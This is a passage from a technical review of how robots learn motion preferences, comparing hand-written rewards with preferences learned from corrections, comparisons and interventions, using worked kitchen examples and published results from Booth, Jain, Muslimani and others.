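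These rankings partly reflect how fast each program learned, so the result applies less to a planner that scores a fixed list of routes. Two such planners with the same list and formula will pick the same route. Overfitting becomes a risk again when the planners search differently, as in the living-room example.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards encoded the task correctly. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did. One participant's reward gave these values:

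| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The participant had ranked the four states by how good they seemed, and thought not being thirsty was better than not being hungry. But the program maximises total reward over many steps, and staying at the water and drinking indefinitely earned the most. Most participants (83%) graded states this way, while 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. An engineer who sets costs per waypoint could easily make the same mistake.

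Booth and colleagues counted participants as having overfitted their reward if any reward they had discarded did much better than the one they submitted with any one of three standard algorithms. By this demanding measure, 15 of the 22 participants to whom it applied (68%) had overfitted. One of them submitted a reward that scored 1,031 with a standard algorithm, after discarding one that scored 138,092 with the same algorithm. Participants could win a $10 bonus for good results with their own choice of algorithm, so they had no reason to care about the others. Tuned rewards therefore often don't carry over to other algorithms, but the result doesn't show that the participants did badly at the task they were given.

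### Reading a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that designers will make such mistakes and change how the robot reads the reward. In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written weights as a clue to what the designer wants, and considers the scenes that the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to write weights that produce good behaviour in those scenes:

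P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

Here w̃ stands for the written weights and w for a guess at the true ones. The list φ̃ contains the features of the behaviour that the written weights produce in the design scenes, so w · φ̃ is the score that this behaviour would get if that guess were right. The number β represents the designer's competence. The robot applies Bayes' rule to this formula to find which true weights are plausible.

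Suppose the engineer wrote −0.3 after testing only in the first kitchen. Any weight more negative than −0.13 would have produced the same route there, so the robot should conclude that the true weight is probably in that range, rather than exactly −0.3. If the test kitchen had no candles, any weight on candles would have produced the same behaviour, so the robot learns nothing about them. It can then plan for the worst plausible case and keep away from candles. In simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot used this method to avoid lava that it crossed when it took the reward literally.

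Booth and colleagues' results partly support the assumption, since most participants' rewards worked in the easy layouts and many failed in the hard ones. But 17% failed even in the easy layouts, and a robot that trusted those designers would draw the wrong conclusions. The robot also needs some feature it can use to recognize that a candle is new. If it avoids everything that was missing from the test kitchen, it will also take unnecessary detours around harmless objects such as tea towels.

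*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same kind of reasoning to help the designer before anyone uses the robot. Its program tracks which true weights are still plausible and proposes the scene that should narrow them down most. In the kitchen, if the egg weight could be anywhere between −0.13 and −0.37, a useful scene would have three waypoints above the eggs and a detour of 75 centimetres. The designer's answer would then show whether the weight is above or below −0.25.

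He and Dragan asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to write rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. The experts revised their rewards over four rounds, using scenes proposed by a program, scenes with the most crowded traffic, or random scenes. He and Dragan then counted how often the car failed seven tests, such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. The program's scenes led to the fewest failures on average. Some of these scenes looked easy, including a nearly empty road on which the car crashed.

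Since the seven tests were already written down, He and Dragan could have made them hard constraints. They chose not to because a car sometimes has to break such a rule, for instance by braking hard when it comes upon an accident. The tests also miss some bad driving, such as following too closely. The method itself can propose only scenes that its simulator can produce, so the designer won't see a candle unless someone has added candles to the simulator.

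### The case for writing rewards by hand

In the studies up to 2023, people worked mostly without help. Muslimani and colleagues found in 2025 that a simple tool can improve one step, choosing between rewards that somebody has already written. Their tool measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. Without ties, the measure is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. In the toy driving example, the reward ranks a 10% risk of a crash, with an expected reward of 4, above staying parked, with a reward of 0. Someone who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward on that pair and agrees on the other five, so the measure is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

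In the study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the game Hungry Thirsty. When they saw only the functions, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time, and six of them did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time when they also saw the measure, and 95% when a chart was added. The test favoured the measure because Muslimani and colleagues calculated the "expert" ranking of trajectories from the game's true objective. A real expert would have to rank the trajectories and would be less consistent. The measure therefore requires data from people, which removes one advantage of writing rewards by hand.

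That advantage matters most before the robot has done anything. On the first day, an engineer can penalise the robot for carrying a pan over someone's head, without asking anyone to watch it do so.

Written rewards are also easy to inspect. Knox and colleagues found by arithmetic alone that the formulas scored crashes higher than parked cars. An engineer who finds such a fault can see which number caused it. The same is true of a learned weighted sum whose features people understand, but much less so of a large neural network.

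Booth and colleagues' participants could also have avoided many of their errors with better habits. In Hungry Thirsty, a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise describes the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added hints to the reward. However, a safety preference rarely has such an obvious formula.

Designers can also write fewer weights by stating some requirements directly as constraints. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) proposes this approach and concludes that no single method suits every application. These studies show that people often write bad rewards, but none of them gave a learned reward the same test, so they don't show whether learning would have produced fewer mistakes.

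## How a robot learns preferences from corrections and comparisons

A robot learns the weights in its score by showing a person what it would do. An algorithm then changes the weights to fit the person's reaction.

That reaction can fall far short of demonstrating the ideal motion. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, applied this idea to web search. Suppose a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D. The clicks suggest that B, D, A, C would have been a better list, though not necessarily the best possible one. To check this, they took search records from 16 students who had used Google to answer questions, and they moved the clicked pages to the top of each list. Based on human relevance judgements, the new list was better for about 60% of the questions and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases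 it was identical.

They named this arrangement coactive learning and guessed that it would also suit personal robots. A year later, Joachims and the Cornell roboticists applied it to robot arms.

### Turning a correction into weights

Jain and colleagues call their algorithm the Trajectory Preference Perceptron. It repeats a short cycle:

1. The planner samples a set of trajectories that hit nothing.
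2. The robot scores them with its current weights and proposes the one with the highest score.
3. The user accepts the proposal or supplies a trajectory that is somewhat better.
4. The robot adds the difference between the two trajectories' features to its weights.

In symbols, the last step is

w ← w + φ(user's trajectory) − φ(robot's trajectory)

The user can supply the better trajectory in several ways. With re-ranking, the user watches simulated trajectories in order of score on a touch screen and taps the first one that is better than the top-ranked one. The Baxter robot has a mode in which its arm becomes almost weightless when somebody holds its wrist, so the user can move a single bad waypoint by hand. The PR2 robot lacks this mode, so its users drag the waypoint on a screen.

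Moving a waypoint helps when the robot has ranked its trajectories correctly but all of them are bad, because the user then has no better one to tap. In the Cornell user study, people training the Baxter gave an average of about three re-rankings and two hand corrections per task. They watched the proposals in a simulator before the robot moved, because its early proposals can be far from acceptable.

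The weights for pairs of objects make up one part of the score:

s = Σ Σ aₚ · b_q · (w_pq · φ)

The first sum runs over every combination of a waypoint and an object that is either close to the load or directly below it. The second runs over pairs of attributes. The label aₚ is 1 if the object has attribute p and 0 otherwise, and b_q is defined the same way for the load and attribute q. A weight therefore counts only when both labels are 1. For each waypoint and object, φ lists four features: the distances to a collision along the three axes, and the "directly below" feature.

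The order of the two attributes matters because carrying a heavy load above a fragile object is dangerous, while the reverse usually isn't. When a robot carries hot coffee past a laptop, the load has two attributes (hot and liquid) and the laptop has two (fragile and electronic), so 16 of the model's 144 weights for pairs of objects apply.

Of the 75 features of the whole trajectory, 27 describe the arm's posture, 28 describe how the load tilts and swings, and 20 describe the load's distance from surfaces and from the goal. The robot computes most of these separately for the beginning, middle and end of the motion because a cup, for example, has to come close to other objects when the robot puts it down, but not on the way there.

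### One correction, followed through

At first, all the weights are zero, so every trajectory scores zero and the robot's choice is arbitrary. Suppose it proposes carrying the heavy pan straight across the eggs, with three waypoints above them, and the user supplies a path around them. The feature for a heavy load directly above a fragile object is 3 for the robot's path and 0 for the user's. Its weight becomes

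0 + (0 − 3) = −3

Later the robot has to move an iron weight across a table with wine glasses on it. It has never handled either object, but the labels are again heavy and fragile. A route with two waypoints above the glasses scores 2 × (−3) = −6 and a route around them scores 0, so the robot goes around without any new teaching.

These figures are for only one weight. The other weights update in the same way, each by the difference in its own feature, and they also affect the scores in the new scene. If path length were a feature, the user's longer path would shift its weight in favour of long paths, and a later correction would have to shift it back.

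The size of the weight change depends on the trajectories, not on how strongly the user feels. If the planner had placed its waypoints half as far apart, the same correction would have produced a weight of about −6. If the user accepts a proposal, the weights do not change.

### How good the corrections have to be

Users are often inaccurate when they correct a robot arm, so Shivaswamy and Joachims define how much a correction has to help. Let s* be the user's true score, y the robot's trajectory, ȳ the user's and y* the best one. Feedback is α-informative if

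s*(ȳ) ≥ s*(y) + α [s*(y*) − s*(y)] − ξ

The number α (0 < α ≤ 1) is the fraction of the possible improvement that the user achieves. The slack ξ measures how far a correction falls short of that fraction.

Suppose the true weights in the kitchen are −0.3 for each waypoint above the eggs and −1 for each metre. The straight route scores −1.9 and the best route −1.4, so the largest possible improvement is 0.5. The user pushes one waypoint clear of the eggs, which leaves two above them and lengthens the path to 1.1 metres. The new score is −1.7, an improvement of 0.2 out of a possible 0.5, so α is 0.4. If the user had instead supplied the long route behind the laptop, which scores −2.1, the correction would have lowered the score by 0.2. An α of 0.4 requires an improvement of 0.2, so the slack would be 0.4.

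Jain and colleagues require the condition to hold only on average over the corrections that a user might give, which allows for slips. They then bound the average regret, which is the average gap in true score between the best trajectory and the robot's proposal, over T rounds:

E[REG] ≤ 2C‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/αT) Σ ξ

Here ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weight vector and C is the maximum length of a trajectory's feature vector. If the slack is zero, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. The algorithm doesn't need α as an input.

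The proof compares how fast the learned weights grow with how much the user has improved the robot's trajectories:

- Each correction brings the weights closer in direction to the true ones. The product w · w* rises by exactly the improvement in the user's true score.
- The weights can't grow quickly. The robot proposed the trajectory with the highest current score, so a correction never points further along the current weights. After T corrections their length is at most 2C√T.
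- The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. The total improvement over T rounds is therefore at most 2C‖w*‖√T, and the average per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

The user always achieves at least the fraction α of the possible improvement, apart from slack, so a small average improvement means little was left to improve.

The second step assumes that the user's trajectory didn't score higher than the robot's under the current weights. With re-ranking, the assumption always holds, because the user picks from a list the robot has already ranked. When the user moves a waypoint by hand, the new path may not be on the list, so the assumption can fail.

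The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. No trajectory can have a regret above 2C‖w*‖, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds 1/α². That takes seven rounds with an α of 0.4 and more than a hundred with an α of 0.1. Experiments are needed to show whether a robot improves after five corrections. Steady errors also keep the bound from reaching zero. If the slack averages 0.04 and α is 0.4, the bound never falls below 0.1, however long the training lasts.

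The bound's main weakness for safety is that it concerns an average. A robot could carry a pan over someone's head once and still meet the bound, provided that it behaved well often enough afterwards. The bound also depends on the assumption that the user's true score is a weighted sum of the robot's features.

No other algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with a sequence of tasks in which each depends on a weight that no earlier task involved, so earlier feedback doesn't help the learner with the next task. Attributes are useful because different household tasks can share them. For example, pans and iron weights have the same label, so one correction can apply to both.

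### Learning from choices between two trajectories

Many newer systems ask the user to choose between two trajectories instead of improving one. People don't always pick the option with the higher score, especially when the two are close, so these systems predict a probability. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR_A) / [exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)]

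R is the score of each trajectory, and β is how consistently the person follows the scores. For a given β, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. With an egg weight of −0.3, the careful route, which passes between the eggs and the person, scores −1.4 and the straight route scores −1.9, a difference of 0.5. The model then predicts that the person picks the careful route 50% of the time if β is 0, 62% if β is 1, and 99% if β is 10.

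An algorithm learns the weights by looking for those that make the person's answers most probable. It minimises the cross-entropy, the sum of −ln P over all the answers, where P is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Suppose the owner of the eggs picks the careful route. With β at 1, that answer adds 0.47 to the sum if the egg weight is −0.3 and 0.74 if it is −0.1, so −0.3 fits the answer better.

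On its own, this answer would push the weight towards minus infinity, since a stronger weight always makes the choice more probable. The owner's second answer prevents this, because their preference for the straight route over the long one behind the laptop becomes less probable as the weight gets stronger. A weight of −0.25, the midpoint of the range that the two answers allow, fits them best. But −0.3 fits almost as well, with a total loss of 1.072 compared with 1.067 at −0.25.

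This method is closely related to the perceptron. Each answer moves the weights along the same feature difference, but the change is multiplied by 1 − P, so a surprising answer changes the weights more. In the first kitchen correction, all the weights are zero and P is one half. With the step size and β both set to 1, the heavy-over-fragile weight moves to −1.5 instead of −3. If the user gives the same answer again, P is now 0.99 (counting this weight alone), so the weight hardly moves.

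The same method works with nonlinear scores. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) use a neural network that assigns a reward to each moment of a trajectory, and they fit it to people's choices with the same Bradley-Terry formula. A network has far more numbers to set than a weighted sum. Zhou and Biyik note that each comparison supplies at most one bit of information. Ten comparisons can therefore single out one of about a thousand possibilities at best, and training a network may take thousands of comparisons.

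### Asking the most useful question

Since answers carry so little information, it matters which two trajectories the robot shows. A robot that keeps a probability for each possible set of weights can calculate in advance how much an answer should tell it. The usual measure is mutual information:

I = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the robot knew the weights, because people answer inconsistently.

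Suppose the egg weight is either −0.1 or −0.4, with equal probability, and β is 10. The robot can ask the owner to choose between the careful route and the straight one. The owner would pick the careful route 27% of the time if the weight is −0.1, and almost always if it is −0.4. On average, the answer would give the robot about 0.53 bits of information about the weight.

The robot learns nothing from asking the owner to choose between the careful route and the one behind the laptop, since neither passes over the eggs and both possible weights predict the same answer. Comparing two nearly identical routes is just as uninformative, because the owner's answer would be close to random under either weight. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) adds a model of how confidently people can answer, so that the robot favours comparisons they can judge reliably.

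With many weights, the robot can't compute these averages exactly, so it draws a sample of possible weights from its current probabilities and averages over those. Sampling whole neural networks takes a lot of computation, so Zhou and Biyik vary each network along only a few directions.

Choosing questions this way can greatly reduce the number a robot needs to ask. In a simulated human-robot system, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimates that a robot needed 958 random questions to reduce its preference errors to 10%, but 563 when it chose them by mutual information. A rule that also concentrated on unresolved boundaries between preferences needed 413, which is still far more than most people would answer.

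### Changing the scene as well as the routes

The arrangement of the table can limit what the robot can learn from its questions. If the eggs sit in a corner that no sensible route crosses, egg weights of −0.1 and −0.4 produce the same motion, so the robot can't find out which is right by asking about routes. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot rearrange the scene in simulation, much as He and Dragan's program proposed test scenes to people writing rewards.

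CRED draws many possible sets of weights and keeps a few that differ as much as possible. It plans the trajectory that would be best if each set were the true one, then picks the pair of trajectories that would make the most informative question. An outer search moves the objects around the simulated table to find a layout in which the best question is even more informative.

Their tabletop task closely resembles the kitchen example. A robot carries coffee across a cluttered table, and the features are the trajectory's length and the number of waypoints above each of fruit, accessories and electronics. In a study, 25 people each answered six questions per method. Tung and colleagues told them to prefer routes that avoid electronics, so the true weights were known in advance: −2.0 for electronics, −0.1 each for fruit and accessories, and −1.0 for length, before scaling.

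| How the robot chose its questions | Median correlation between learned and true rewards |
|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 |
| Random trajectories in random scenes | 0.75 |
| Trajectories from its current best guess, with some noise, in a fixed scene | 0.51 |

CRED's advantage over the best-guess method was statistically significant, but its advantage over random trajectories in random scenes was not. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer. Six answers were enough partly because there were only four weights to learn and people were following an instruction. The study shows that good questions can recover a simple preference that people already have clearly in mind, but not how well the method works when they are still making up their minds.

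### Asking about what the teacher neglected

A robot can also use its questions to fill the gaps in earlier teaching. Someone who demonstrates how to carry a mug of coffee may watch the laptop carefully and mostly ignore how close the mug comes to a person. The demonstrations then give the robot a misleading weight for distance to people, and the robot may waste its first questions correcting that mistake.

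In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot sort the features before it asks questions. The robot keeps what it learned about features that the demonstrations handled consistently. It discards what it learned about features they neglected and treats those weights as unknown. It assumes weights near zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant, such as distance to an apple. The mutual-information rule then picks questions about the neglected features without further instructions. The robot also tells the person which feature to look at.

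In simulation, this sorting improved the reward of the robot's chosen trajectories by 13.0% after five questions, compared with the standard method. In a study with 12 people, the sorting and the explanations each improved the result, and they worked better together. However, the experimenters gave the program the correct list of neglected features. A robot in a home would have to work out that list from the demonstrations, and mistakes in the list would affect the questions it asked.

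One drawback of telling people to attend to one feature is that they may not know how to weigh it against the others. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors". In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest. This is a serious limitation for the eggs, where the hard part is learning how long a detour is worth taking. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but leave the details to future work.

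The researchers showed the trajectories in simulation because running arbitrary ones on a real arm would be unsafe. A safety filter would prevent dangerous motions, but it would also remove the bad examples, and a reward learned only from acceptable motions tends to give too high a score to motions that people would reject.

### Learning from interruptions

People also reveal preferences when they stop a robot from doing something. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm by reinforcement learning while a human operator watched and took over when necessary. Each takeover gives a pair of actions for the same situation. The operator's action counts as preferred, and the action the robot was about to take counts as rejected.

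Training moves the robot's action towards the preferred one and away from the rejected one. It does so by reducing

g × (distance to the preferred action − distance to the rejected action)

The number g lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the situation. It is high where the robot estimates that the operator's action is better than the one the robot would now take, and it falls as the robot learns to do as well as the operator. Where nobody has intervened, training pushes g towards zero. The system therefore doesn't treat a lack of intervention as approval, which is sensible because the operator may have missed something.

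One task was to press a bell from above, since a push from the side could tip it over. Without the preference data, the robot tended to go for fast contact and often moved sideways near the bell. With the data, it pressed the bell successfully in every test. It also pushed a ball successfully in 70% of tests, against 46% for the best of five other methods, and moved a sandbag in 68%, against 66%. When Mo and colleagues trained the robot on preferences alone, without reinforcement learning from the task's reward, success on the bell fell to 34%.

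On the sandbag task, they also tested rougher interventions, in which the operator moved the arm somewhere safe but didn't help it towards the goal. Success fell from 68% to 52%, and from 66% to 30% for a method that partly imitates the operator. This fits the idea behind coactive learning that a correction only has to be better than what the robot was going to do. An algorithm that treats the correction as ideal will copy its faults.

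### What people still write by hand

Each of these methods relies on features or categories set before learning begins. The Cornell group chose its system's attributes, features and form of score. CRED's designers classed both phones and laptops as electronics, so the robot can't learn that its owner worries about only one of them. Merker and colleagues assume the robot already has a list of candidate features, which might come from an engineer, a learning algorithm or a language model.

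Neural networks reduce this work but don't remove it. The *OHP-RL* robot learns from camera images and the arm's own sensors, without labels such as heavy or fragile. Its designers still chose those inputs, defined success for each task and wrote the formula that turns a takeover into a change of behaviour.

A robot can learn a preference correctly and still fail to apply it when an object lacks the right label. If its vision program doesn't label a wine glass as fragile, the weight of −3 that it learned from the eggs doesn't apply, and the robot may carry the iron weight straight over the glass.

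## Measured comparisons of hand-written and learned preferences

The Cornell group tested its learned planner against a hand-coded one on 35 household tasks for a PR2 robot and 16 grocery-checkout tasks for a Baxter. Jain and colleagues grouped the tasks by what mattered most in each:

- The load itself, as in pouring water, putting a pen in a holder or moving a flower vase.
- Nearby objects, as in carrying an egg carton, moving a heavy metal box near a glass table or carrying water past a laptop.
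- Nearby people, as in moving a knife, a cup of hot coffee or a bowl of water close to someone.

Experts rated 2,100 household trajectories and 1,300 grocery trajectories from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. The ratings served only to mark the planners, and the main comparison covered four of them:

- The geometric planner looks for a path that hits nothing and ignores preferences.
- The manual planner also follows some hand-coded preferences, such as keeping a glass of water upright.
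- The learned planner is the Trajectory Preference Perceptron, which adjusts its weights after each correction.
- MMP-online is another learning algorithm. It also learns from corrections, but it treats every correction as the ideal trajectory.

### How the ranking score works

Jain and colleagues marked the planners with a measure from web search, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It measures how close a ranked list comes to the best possible order, and it gives the top places the most influence. For the first k places, the calculation starts with

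DCG@k = l₁/log₂2 + l₂/log₂3 + … + l_k/log₂(k + 1)

where l₁ is the expert's rating of the trajectory in first place, l₂ the rating of the one in second place, and so on. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG@k, which is 1 for a perfect list.

Suppose an expert gives the kitchen route between the eggs and the person a 5, the route behind the laptop a 4 and the straight route over the eggs a 1. A planner ranks the straight route first, the route between the eggs and the person second and the laptop route third. Its DCG@3 is 1 + 5/1.58 + 4/2, or about 6.15, and the best order would get 5 + 4/1.58 + 1/2, or about 8.02. The planner's nDCG@3 is therefore 0.77, which looks fairly good even though its first choice, carrying a pan over the eggs, is the route the expert rated lowest.

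nDCG@1 scores only the first item in the ranking, so here it is 1/5, or 0.2. It is the better measure for a robot that carries out its first choice without asking anyone. Jain and colleagues suggest nDCG@3 for robots that work under human supervision.

Ratings start at 1, so nDCG@1 can't fall below 0.2, and a score of 0.4 is poor. The metric compares the robot's choice with the best trajectory on the list, so choosing the least bad trajectory earns a score of 1 even if all of them are bad.

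### The results

These are the nDCG@1 scores. The learned planner and MMP-online started each task with no training, and their scores are averages over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Setting and focus of the task | Geometric | Manual | MMP-online | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household: load | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Household: nearby objects | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Household: nearby people | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
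| **Household average** | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Grocery: load | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Grocery: nearby objects | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Grocery: nearby people | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| **Grocery average** | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

If the best trajectory in every household task were rated 5, the averages would correspond to ratings of 1.9 for the geometric planner's first choice, 2.2 for the manual planner's and 4.25 for the learned planner's. Jain and colleagues call the manual planner's 0.44 an nDCG@3 score in their text, but their table lists it as nDCG@1 and gives 0.48 for nDCG@3. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because the learned planner's nDCG@3 was 0.78, higher than either figure.

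The manual planner's best score was 0.77, on the grocery tasks with nearby objects, where the learned planner scored 0.90. This is probably because the main example there is an egg carton that the robot must carry upright and close to the surface below, and a rule about keeping things upright covers much of that. The heavy-over-fragile rule concerns eggs underneath the load, but here the robot is holding the eggs.

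On household tasks with nearby objects, the manual planner scored 0.39, slightly below the 0.43 of the planner that ignored preferences. On nDCG@3, the manual planner scored higher, with 0.53 against 0.38. Jain and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, so small differences between planners mean little.

The scores on tasks with nearby people are harder to explain. A rule that keeps a knife half a metre from everybody is among the easiest to write, yet on the grocery tasks with people nearby the manual planner scored 0.33, and the geometric planner scored 0.31. Nobody may have written that rule, or the experts may have cared about something else, such as jerky movements. We can't tell, because Jain and colleagues describe only two hand-coded preferences, keeping a glass of water upright and keeping a flower vase upright. The manual planner may have scored badly because it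 had only a few rules.

Learned preferences can also perform worse than hand-written ones. MMP-online scored 0.45 on the grocery tasks, below the manual planner's 0.57. Jain and colleagues attribute its poor results to the contradictory examples it collects, since people's corrections are often far from ideal.

### How much of the gap comes from learning

The learned planner received up to 20 corrections on the task it was performing, while the manual planner received none. A fairer comparison would also have let someone change the manual planner's rules after each round.

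Jain and colleagues also tested whether preferences carry over to new tasks. They trained the perceptron on similar tasks, then changed the object the robot carried, the surroundings, or both. In all three cases the trained version started with better rankings than the untrained one, although changing both made the task harder. After enough feedback, the two versions did equally well. The fairest comparison with written rules would use the trained version's first attempt at a new task, before any corrections, but the table of averages covers only the untrained version.

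Another comparison shows how much the corrections on the task contributed. A system called Oracle-svm learned directly from the experts' ratings of other trajectories, then ranked new ones without further feedback. It did better than the perceptron at first, but the perceptron overtook it after about five rounds of feedback.

A robot that improves after five corrections is useful, and written rules don't improve by themselves. But quickly fixing a robot's behaviour in one task doesn't necessarily teach it a preference that will work in the next task.

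In the first version of the study, from 2013, Jain and colleagues also gave the learned planner only some of its features at a time. These are the nDCG@1 scores for the grocery tasks with nearby objects:

| Features available to the learned planner | nDCG@1 |
|---|---|
| Pairs of objects | 0.80 |
| Posture of the arm | 0.78 |
| Tilt and movement of the load | 0.88 |
| Load's distance from surfaces and from the goal | 0.75 |
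| All of these | 0.90 |

Only the features for pairs of objects can express "heavy above fragile". But a learner given only features of how the load tilted and moved scored 0.88, and adding all the other features raised the score by just 0.02. A learner given only the arm's posture scored 0.78, about the same as the manual planner's 0.77. Good trajectories within a single task probably have similar postures and movements, so a learner can find them without information about what is on the table. High scores on these tasks therefore aren't evidence that the robot had learned the heavy-over-fragile rule.

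The group also did not report a separate score for that rule. Its results for nearby objects combine egg cartons, metal boxes and water near laptops. Every planner had complete knowledge of the scene, so the test did not require recognising what is heavy or fragile. The ratings record an expert's opinion of each motion, not how often anything broke.

A direct test would use scenes in which the shortest path passes over something fragile. An engineer and a learning algorithm would get the same object labels, features and number of hours with the robot. The researchers would then change the objects and the room, allow no more corrections, and count how often each planner carried something heavy over something fragile without a good reason.

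### Training by users

In the user study, five undergraduates each trained the Baxter on ten grocery tasks, correcting it until they were satisfied with its first choice. They took 5.5 minutes per task on average, or just under an hour for all ten. Individual users averaged between 4.6 and 7.8 minutes per task. Two more undergraduates trained the PR2 on household tasks, but Jain and colleagues give no times for them because the PR2's correction software required previous experience.

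In one example, the robot at first carried a bowl of water over a person. After six corrections, it carried the bowl around the person. On average, users of both robots rated their own final trajectories 3.8 out of 5.

The participants also rated Oracle-svm's trajectories, but not the manual planner's. The study therefore shows that people without robotics training can correct a robot fairly quickly, but it doesn't show whether they would prefer the resulting trajectories to ones planned from hand-written rules.

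Two of the five grocery users gave low ratings to Oracle-svm's trajectories. Jain and colleagues suggest that these users' preferences differed from those of the expert whose ratings were used to train it. Every score in the main table was based on the same kind of expert rating, so a planner that scores well there may suit some users less well.

### A written rule that nearly kept up

A later Cornell project, *PlanIt* (Jain, Das and colleagues, 2014), compared learned preferences with a stronger hand-written rule. It studied how a robot should drive through a room without disturbing people. The researchers built 122 simulated bedrooms and living rooms with people doing things such as watching television, talking or working. Internet users watched short videos of a PR2 robot moving through these rooms and marked parts of each video as good, neutral or bad. The project collected labels for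 2,500 trajectories and scored each trajectory by its worst mark.

An algorithm used these labels to learn, for each activity, a cost that depends on the robot's position. The designers chose the general shape of these costs, such as a bell curve around a person at work, and the algorithm fitted 30 numbers. Because the users didn't say which activity the robot had disturbed, the algorithm alternated between estimating which activity each label referred to and refitting the costs, a procedure called expectation-maximisation.

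The learned costs contain some sensible detail. The cost of a robot crossing between a television and its viewer is higher near the viewer than near the screen. When it crosses between two people who are talking, the cost is the same near either person. People at work don't like a robot passing behind them.

The main hand-written baseline counted how often a trajectory interfered with somebody's activity, using rules based on an expert's opinion. Jain and colleagues took pairs of trajectories with different scores and measured how often each method ranked the worse trajectory above the better one. Guessing would give an error rate of about 0.5.

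| Method | Errors in bedrooms | Errors in living rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from objects, root mean square | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Distance from objects, exponential penalty | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Count of interferences | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Count multiplied by the exponential penalty | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trajectory Preference Perceptron | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| PlanIt, trained on the same type of room | 0.32 | 0.19 |
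| PlanIt, trained on the other type of room | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that learning from data is a better alternative to hand-designed costs. Their results clearly support this for the two costs based on distance, which did only a little better than guessing. The count of interferences came much closer to PlanIt. In bedrooms, it made slightly fewer errors than the PlanIt cost that had learned from other bedrooms. Even PlanIt's best results beat the count by only about one standard error or less, with standard errors between 0.03 and 0.06. The count also made fewer errors than the perceptron in both types of room, although the perceptron had learned from fewer rooms.

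However, this error rate favours a count. Under the published definition, a method makes an error only if it gives the better trajectory a higher cost, so a tie is never an error. A method that gave every trajectory the same cost would have an error rate of zero. Counts are whole numbers and often tie, as when two trajectories each interrupt one person. This may partly explain why multiplying the count by another cost, which breaks many of the ties, seemed to make it worse. Jain and colleagues also compared the methods by nDCG and report that PlanIt ranked trajectories best.

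Oddly, PlanIt also did better when it trained on the other type of room than when it trained on the type it was tested on. The standard errors are large enough that the difference may be chance. Jain and colleagues suggest that bedrooms are harder to learn from because theirs contained more activities, three on average compared with about two in living rooms. If so, training on bedrooms should have given worse results in living rooms than training on living rooms did, but the results were slightly better.

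PlanIt is probably slightly better than the hand-written count of interruptions. Most of the improvement over the distance costs came from recognizing that people dislike interruptions, which an expert had written as a rule. The egg feature in the kitchen example is a similar count. If PlanIt's results hold for other tasks, an engineer who thinks of the right count can get much of the benefit by hand, and learning can then add finer distinctions.

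### Setting eight weights by hand

The Cornell studies give little detail about how the rules were written. More recently, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) watched people write rewards, then compared those rewards with ones learned from human choices. They used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight features: changes in distance to the landing pad, speed, tilt and leg contact; use of each of two types of engine; crashing; and landing safely.

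One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better clip in each. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, watched 15 of these pairs and adjusted the eight weights to match the researcher's choices. After every change, five of them saw the total reward that their weights gave each clip. The other six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which the group had tested in 2025. It measures agreement with a person's choices on a scale from −1 to 1.

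Muslimani and colleagues then trained simulated landers with each finished reward and recorded how often the landers touched down with at least one leg on the pad. They did the same with rewards that two algorithms had learned from all 148 choices, and with the game's established hand-written reward.

| Source of the reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Five practitioners without the coefficient | 0.20 |
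| Six practitioners with the coefficient | 0.63 |
| Learned with cross-entropy | 0.50 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 0.70 |
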